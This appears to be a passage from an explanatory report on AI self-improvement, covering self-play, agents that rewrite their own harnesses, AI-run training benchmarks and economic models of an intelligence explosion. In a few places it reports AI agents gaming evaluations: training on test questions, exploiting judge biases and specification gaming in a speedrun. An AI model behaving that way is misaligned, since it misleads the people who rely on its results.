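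Huang and colleagues suspected that a form of collapse contributed to R-Zero's decline. Wang and colleagues found a way to see the decline coming. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts those of the next. Their measure is

*C* = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round.

When *C* is near zero, the new round contains almost nothing that the previous one did not. In their R-Zero run, *C* came close to zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to fall. They report the same pattern for five other methods. *C* is useful for predicting when to stop a particular run, but it gives little idea of how far a better method could go.

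### New abilities or sharper old ones

Self-training may also be limited by what the model could already do. If every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

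Suppose a pretrained model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its tries. It will solve about two of them on the first try, but about 92 within 128 tries. A trained model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 is far more useful, but it solves fewer problems when both models get 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they had started from overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the pretrained model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.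 The team concluded that training mostly sharpens existing abilities and can narrow their range. Distillation did let a model solve new problems, because it learned from a stronger model's solutions.

If they are right, the gains from reinforcement learning are easier to forecast. A developer could estimate the ceiling in advance by sampling the pretrained model many times, and exceeding it would require better pretraining or outside help.

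Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites *ProRL*, which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can reason about, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which argues that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Combination can blur the distinction between sharpening old skills and learning new ones. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. Training that only sharpened ten existing skills would then have given the model what is, for practical purposes, a new ability.

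Some evidence supports the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from presenting answers in the right format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training steered search agents towards the more successful of their existing strategies and added hardly any new ones. Training had a larger effect on how the agents combined the passages they found.

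*KARL* (2026) reports a larger change in agents that answer questions by searching for information. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of sixteen. This is strong evidence of a practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, since Yue and colleagues' pretrained models often needed many more to match the trained ones.

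Self-Guided Self-Play is a better test, because Bailey and colleagues also let the original model make repeated attempts without any training. Self-play solved more targets than the untrained model. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it ran for about twice as many generations. The Conjecturer's easier statements probably explain much of this, since they gave the Solver problems it could solve while the target was still too hard.

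The results so far suggest that short training on problems a model can sometimes solve mostly sharpens its existing abilities, while longer training with suitable intermediate problems can extend them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) reports that just making a model's likely answers more likely brought small, unstable gains, whereas rewarding correct answers brought larger and steadier ones.

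### Fields without a cheap verifier

Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play and found that most of it deals with fields such as mathematics and programming, which have a verifier. No comparable verifier exists for essays, legal advice or scientific hypotheses. The usual substitute is a language model that judges the answers, but a model trained on those judgments may learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

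To measure the problem, Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons designed to reveal biases towards length, formatting and tone. Without further instructions, the models chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, no better than chance. With a rubric that set out what a good answer should contain, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. Even the best model was still wrong in about one comparison in six, which would leave a model trained on its judgments plenty of errors to exploit.

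*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses such comparisons for training. The model compares pairs of its own answers against a rubric, and the better answers get more reward. After training, its answers beat the original model's 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% of the time at 14 billion (50% would mean no change). Larger models benefited more, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. But a model's win rate against its earlier version does not measure how close it is to a good human writer.

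Other systems change where the grades come from. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the Challenger and the Solver, so the judge can improve as the answers do. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions for a search agent, and an external search engine supplies the information needed to answer them. The search engine brings in facts the model could not have produced itself, but the method works best for questions with definite answers.

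Developers might not need a verifier in every field if the gains from mathematics and programming carry over to other fields. The Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 10.9 or 15.2 points in mathematics, depending on the starting model, from practising on its own programming puzzles. Models that trained on programming problems chosen by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. R-Quest, which trains models only on mathematics, improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 5.5 points in mathematics, 3.9 in programming and 4.0 on tests of general reasoning.

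Most of the gain therefore carried over, although Li and colleagues picked the best round separately for each subject, which somewhat inflates all three figures. The general tests cover hundreds of subjects, but every question has a definite answer, so a program can check responses against a key. These tests do not measure whether a model has become better at writing a persuasive legal brief or choosing a research question.

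## Tests of AI agents that carry out AI research

In the self-training experiments, the learning method stayed fixed, but the research loop depends on AI systems improving that method. Since 2025, several groups have tested on a small scale whether AI agents can do this. They gave an agent a numerically scored AI research task, such as making a training program faster, and compared its result with what people had achieved.

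### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. Rewriting the harness costs much less than training a new model, so some tests of self-improvement change only the harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then attempted a set of programming problems, and it joined the archive if it could still edit code.

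A run on SWE-bench, a test of how well agents fix problems in existing software, took about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, but below the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final agent scored far above Aider, which people had spent over a year developing and testing on the same problems. Most of the new features were practical, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

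In another version of the experiment, the original agent did all the rewriting. That version improved at first, but its gains quickly tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This is evidence that one improvement made the next one easier. The feedback was limited, though, because the language model never changed and the deliberately simple starting agent lacked features that human-built agents already had.

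Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, tried something similar with AI research tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE². An outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner agent, which then works on a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's prompts. Every version gets the same dollar budget and is graded on test data it cannot see. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher than the best version so far.

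In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years. The team then compared the agents on four outside tests.

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
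| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The experiment doesn't show two years of human work being done in eight days, which would be about ninety times human speed. The outer agent that wrote the rewrites was the human-built product, running on Claude Opus 4.7, so the eight-day run relied on the two years of work behind that product. The leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are about the size of the statistical error or smaller. On ALE-Bench the simple starting agent already scored slightly higher than the human-built one, so Weco's two years of work had produced no advantage there for AIDE² to match. The lead in weather forecasting is large, but it comes from three runs of a single task.

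The work was also narrow, since both language models stayed fixed. One major change made the agent's prompts much shorter, by a factor of about 50 on two of the tests, which left more of the budget for further attempts. Another made the agent alternate between several strategies instead of always refining its best solution. These useful engineering improvements carried over to tasks that were not used to select them. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to the results of Fable 5, a much stronger model than the one AIDE² used during its search.

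The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster as the run went on. There was little reason to expect them to, because the same outer agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the improved agent from step 47 in the outer role in three new runs, and the human-built agent in that role in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs led by the improved agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be a big advantage if real, but the team considered three runs too few to tell.

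### AlphaEvolve and Google's training runs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that worked on software Google uses to train its models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests check and score each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve made one heavily used matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments and would have taken experts weeks. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power on average.

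AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it improved the process that produces its own language model. But a 1% cut in training time takes only one day off a 100-day run, too little to bring the next discovery noticeably closer. Even thirty such cuts would shorten the run by only about a quarter. People also chose what AlphaEvolve worked on. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*) that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact.

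Some later users of AlphaEvolve gained much more than Google did. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models, according to daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*. Google probably gained less because its engineers had left fewer easy improvements to find.

### Agents that train other models

Training a whole model is a broader task than speeding up one routine. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small pretrained model, one AI chip, ten hours and a target test. The agent has to find data on the internet, choose a training method and write all the code. If a language model used as a judge finds that the agent cheated, for example by training on the test questions, the agent gets only the score the model had before the agent trained it. The full score averages the results for four small models on seven tests, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page.

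*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November 2026 for one of these models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5. The version tuned by Qwen's own developers scored 44.8, so the agent closed 79% of the gap. The agent's version beat the developers' version at calling software functions correctly, which is easy to check automatically, by 93.5 to 84.0. It did far worse on writing quality, which is harder to check, scoring 13.6 against 49.2.

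The comparison favours the agent in that it can prepare a model for a single test, while the developers' version has to handle every kind of request. But the agent had only ten hours on one chip, a limit the developers did not face. The share of the gap that the agent closes also depends on the choice of tests. The newer version of the benchmark in *RSI-Prime* (2026) leaves out function calling, and under its weighting of the tests the agent would have closed only about three quarters of the gap. PostTrainBench cannot show whether one improvement makes the next easier, because the small model that the agent trains does not go on to do the agent's work.

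### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how an agent can make quick progress and then stop. Both work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly, but they can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

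λ·e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−*r*_H *x*_H),

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. Each unit of money spent on the robot picks half of the apples still within its reach, and each unit spent on people picks 10% of all the remaining apples. The robot alone would leave 80 apples after one unit, then 70, 65 and 62.5, and never fewer than 60. People alone would leave 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59, so they would overtake the robot at the fifth unit. The best plan is to spend two units on the robot and the rest on people, because a third unit would pick only five apples if spent on the robot, but seven if spent on people.

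The next table compares the number of apples left under this plan with the number left under a different kind of AI, which permanently makes people work twice as fast.

| Units spent | People alone | Robot for two units, then people | People at twice the speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | 81 | 70 | 66 |
| 3 | 73 | 63 | 53 |
| 4 | 66 | 57 | 43 |
| 5 | 59 | 51 | 35 |

After one unit of effort, the two kinds of AI look almost the same. From the third unit on, the company with the robot goes back to picking 10% of the remaining apples per unit, while the faster people still pick 19%. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to measure how much another unit of effort improves code that an agent has already optimized. The cheapest way is to run the same agent again from where it stopped. If the second run improves the code by nearly as much as the first, the speed-up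 may last.

METR began a related test in November 2026. It randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up the same training script. This is a fair way to compare two models. A second round starting from the first round's best scripts would also show whether the easy gains had run out.

Cunningham and Shetty support their model with examples from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, together cutting training time by about 11%, but Karpathy considered none of them groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible, 77 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Few of those records involved AI, and two that did improved the time by about 1% each. Cunningham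 and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem. Running it twice would not add twice as much.

A stronger model can find improvements that weaker models do not. In a similar race to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made small adjustments to an earlier record-holder's method, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. The newer Fable improved a faster method on which the other two had made no progress, though its fastest entry may not have kept to the spirit of the rules.

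If stronger models arrive every few months, a series of one-time gains could therefore add up to steady acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty also work out when the process would sustain itself. Suppose each additional centimetre of height brings 30 more apples within reach, and each apple makes the next robot 0.04 centimetres taller. Each centimetre then leads to another 1.2 centimetres (30 × 0.04), and the robots grow ever faster. If the apples thin out to 20 per centimetre, the product falls to 0.8 and growth without human help dies away. This product plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, and nobody has measured it for AI research either.

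The model leaves out the cost of experiments and AI's help to human researchers. It also assumes a fixed number of possible improvements, although a human discovery often creates new things for agents to optimize. Its most useful feature is that it tracks which improvements remain. Most growth models, including those built on returns to research, describe progress with a single number, which doesn't show whether any easy improvements are left.

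### Public records of discovery

If agents were speeding up research in general, public records of discoveries might show it. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in cybersecurity. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But while the number of known flaws in all software grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. Some of the newly found flaws may matter less, although attackers often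 start to use a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

METR thought acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but this count doesn't measure the papers' value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had compiled earlier. In August, METR considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

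METR found no clear acceleration in the seven series that track improvements in algorithms. For example, software improvements to the chess program Stockfish have added about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. These series matter most for the research loop, but they are easy to misread because some are updated only once a year and AI companies may keep their best discoveries secret. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, so outsiders can't use its full ability for this work.

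METR suggests that heavier spending may explain part of the lead in cybersecurity, where Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing flaws. Another possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that old software contains many undiscovered flaws, while competitors have searched the speedruns intensively for years. If that is right, the number of new flaws found in established programs should fall once today's models have checked them, and rise again when stronger models arrive.

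### Choosing what to work on

People chose the problem and the measure of success in all of these tests. Most research does not come with such a measure. For its trial of automated researchers, Anthropic picked a problem whose results a program could score, and noted that most current alignment research is not like that.

Even a good score can miss what makes a result valuable. Muon, a method that people developed for updating a network's parameters, cut the nanoGPT record by 21%. Its larger value came later, when companies used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters, and nobody could have learned of that value from the race. Scores can also make work look better than it is. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received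 a grade had beaten the current best on the score the agent could see and failed only on hidden data, which a researcher exploring a new direction does not have.

Short tests also favour ideas that improve results right away. AIDE² discarded every rewrite that did not immediately raise the grade. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker versions in its archive, and two of its best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, the system made less progress. A new research direction may need months of work before it beats the established method. In pretraining, finding out whether an idea works at full scale can take a large and expensive run, which is why Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be relatively hard for agents.

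Evaluators could test research judgement directly by letting agents choose among open problems, funding the chosen projects for months and comparing the results with those of human teams. This would cost far more than a ten-hour benchmark, and newer models would probably have replaced the tested ones by the time the results were in.

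## Growth models of AI that improves AI software

Nobody has yet let AI run the whole research loop for several generations, so benchmarks can't show whether a long series of AI-made improvements would speed up or slow down. They only measure how much an AI agent improves a program in a few hours or days. Economists have instead used the history of human research to estimate how much more work each improvement took than the one before, and then calculated what would happen if AI did the work.

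### How long each doubling takes

In these models, "software" covers every source of AI progress except additional computing power, including learning algorithms, training data and harnesses. A simple measure of its level, *S*, is the number of equally capable AI researchers a company can run on a fixed set of chips.

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times the software level *S* doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* = 2, doubling the research quadruples *S*, while if *r* = 0.5, it takes four times the research to double *S*. The total research needed to reach level *S* is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*), so each doubling of *S* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it.

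Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When *S* doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times the research but gets it at twice the speed, so it takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. This ratio is below 1 if *r* is above 1, and progress then speeds up. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

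If the first doubling takes three months and *r* = 1.2, each later doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 3 months, 2.7, 2.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 3/(1 − 0.89), or about 27 months. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so they take 3 months, 4.0, 5.4 and so on. The table compares the two cases.

| Doublings | Software compared with the start | Time at *r* = 0.7 | Time at *r* = 1 | Time at *r* = 1.2 |
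|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 30 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 13 years | 30 months | 19 months |
| 20 | 1 million times | 274 years | 5 years | 25 months |

An outside observer might struggle to tell these cases apart after the first few doublings, but after ten doublings they differ by more than a decade.

The calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. In practice they would duplicate some of one another's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. The usual model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general, allows for this:

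growth rate of *S* = *a* · *L*^*p* · *S*^(−β).

Here *L* is the amount of AI labour and *a* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much additional labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns to research are *r* = *p*/β. If *L* is proportional to *S*, each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, which is the earlier formula when *p* = 1. At *r* = 1.2, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.3 raises this ratio from 0.89 to 0.97 and the sum of the series from about 27 months to about 88. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but *p* strongly affects how sharply it accelerates.

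### Why nobody expects infinity

Taken literally, the case with *r* = 1.2 ends with infinitely good software after 27 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen. These researchers expect the model to stop matching reality before then, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish only until they run out of food. Software must have some limit, because no program will make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist.

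The cycles also take time. In the example, the 41st doubling would take less than a day, and a company could hardly train and test a new model that quickly. Ord shows that the infinity remains only if the generation time, the time one cycle of research takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. But the model could still be useful for the part of the curve before it breaks down. If it held for only the first 25 months, software would improve a millionfold in that time.

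### Estimates of *r* from past research

If research effort and software have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and their software doubles in efficiency every 16 months, *r* is 24/16 = 1.5.

The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who studied the chess program Stockfish. Its developers record how many Elo points each change adds, and the researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the most likely value is below 1,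 but a value above 1 is still possible.

The paper also covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of program that solve logical and mathematical problems. The central estimates of *r* were above 1 in all four fields, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For each field, the researchers had only one figure for progress, its average growth rate over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. The same researchers put *r* at about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software seems to have unusually high returns even if they fall short of the threshold of 1.

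Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew a stronger conclusion from similar evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew across several fields. For instance, running an image-recognition program took an eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so *r* is probably above 1. If so, AI that could do all AI research might set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without additional chips.

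All these estimates come from years in which researchers also got much more computing power. Some of the progress may have come from running more experiments, or from trying ideas that only work on larger machines. If so, an estimate that credits all the progress to people is too high. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use rough figures for AI companies in which software efficiency triples each year, computing power grows 3.7-fold and the workforce grows 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, total input also roughly triples each year, and *r* is about 0.96. But in a software intelligence explosion, only the labour would grow. Labour is a third of the input, so the effective returns would fall by a factor of three, to about 0.3.

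### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted for several of these differences in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They started with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and changed it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
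|---|---:|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter AI, which is worth more than additional copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines to try new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Improvements will have become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

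They allow for values of *r* three times lower or higher, from 0.4 to 3.6, and think there is about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

The steps are sensible, but the final value of *r* is so close to 1 that any one of them can determine whether it falls above or below 1. The first adjustment doubles *r* because Davidson and Houlden estimate that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as quadrupling the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would have given an *r* of about 1.0, and 2.5 would have given 1.5.

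Davidson and Houlden also made an estimate that leaves out gains in ability and counts only gains in how efficiently a model of given ability runs. It gives an *r* between 1 and 2, which they take as some support for a value above 1. But it omits the three downward adjustments at the end of the table, and applying just the two for computing power would lower the range to 0.4–0.8. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much gains in ability speed up research, which is hard to measure from historical data.

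### Simulating an explosion

The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI researchers of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. AI labour is then 900 times the human labour it replaces, while the number of chips stays fixed. The program repeats three steps:

1. It doubles the level of software and moves the clock forward by the current doubling time.
2. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
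3. It lowers *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The third step removes the infinity. It also means a run can start with accelerating progress and end with slowing progress. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit (measured in doublings), and progress slows from then on.

The results depend mainly on three parameters. Davidson and Houlden drew random values for each many times, along with values of *p* between 0.15 and 0.6.

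| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900 because AI researchers would duplicate work and wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden cite five researchers whose estimates imply a speed-up of about 10-fold when they were asked for the total, and about 28-fold when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

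To estimate the distance to the limit, they first compared AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸. This leaves room for a ten-thousandfold improvement, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people. They guessed that learning could improve by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ beyond the human level, for example through better teaching material or through algorithms that the brain's physical structure rules out. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as a year of progress.

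The results compare software progress during the explosion with recent progress from software and computing power combined. Three years of that combined progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

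Davidson and Houlden round the first column to about 60% and 20%. They conclude that progress could easily become three times faster over a year and might become ten times faster, but that becoming thirty times faster would require a major change in how AI works.

The one-year results would have been almost the same if every run had stayed at its initial speed for the whole year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. About 60% of the values they allow for the initial speed-up are above six. Ten years of progress requires a 20-fold speed-up, and 17% of the values are above that.

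This is partly a coincidence, because some runs accelerate and others slow down or reach the limit. The returns to research matter more for short bursts. At constant speed, three years of progress in four months would need an 18-fold speed-up. Only 21% of the allowed values exceed that, but 41% of the simulated runs make that much progress in four months. For a forecast of the first year, then, knowing how much AI speeds up research at the start would help as much as knowing *r*.

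### Precise outputs from guessed inputs

A simulated probability of 57% can look like a measurement even when the simulation's inputs are guesses. Davidson and Houlden suppose, for example, that fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm would bring a factor of 3 to 30. They give no strong reason it could not be 300 or 3 million, and physics does little to settle the question. Critics have argued that the long technical presentation will lead readers to overestimate how much evidence supports the forecast.

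Davidson and Houlden warn that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and call the limit on software an especially large source of uncertainty. Davidson has also replied to critics that the model takes only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating the inputs. Leaving out the calculation would have kept the same guesses, but including it makes their consequences easier to see and lets other people replace the assumptions and see what changes.

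Davidson tested the most doubtful input, improvement beyond human learning, by raising the top of its range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, so the probability of the most extreme outcomes depends directly on a guess. The simulation is most useful for finding out which assumptions lead to which kind of takeoff.

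The simulation also assumes that the company stops adding chips and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. More chips would speed up progress, and pauses would slow it down. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before it can do all the research itself. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but they attribute the increase mainly to the more optimistic values they used for *r* and the limit.

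### More copies or better researchers

Ord points out that a model that measures software by the number of AI researchers describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, whereas Good's argument was about intelligence. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies, but more copies can't always make up for lower ability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives this example and finds it implausible.

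Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do slow growth. Given Tadepalli's estimate of how hard it is to substitute one task for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output to only about six times what people achieve alone, and on 90% of tasks to about 370 times. If only capability improves, growth also slows, because the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

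Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and took those for efficiency from earlier studies. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases.

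That result is close to Davidson and Houlden's 60% but has a different emphasis. In 80% of the draws, efficiency was the weaker of the two, so an AI able to do nearly every research task might still not set off an explosion. The 49% also doesn't account for shortages of computing power for experiments or for training new models, and would probably be lower if it did.

### The nine economists' calculation

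Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR give a more general account of these feedback loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in computing power or the human workforce. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In these growth models, whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of three links. More research effort improves software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Economists measure each link's strength as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, an initial improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate, and if it is below 1,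 growth gradually slows, so even automating all research would not guarantee an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of the links from existing data:

- For the returns to research, they used a value of 1. They assumed that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year.
- For the effect of software on ability, they used Epoch AI's index. On that index, a doubling of effective compute has been worth about 4.5 points.

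With those values, progress would sustain itself if 4.5 additional points doubled research effort, which comes to roughly 15% more effort for each point.

They then made a rough comparison with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the effect, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Sustaining acceleration over that whole period would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

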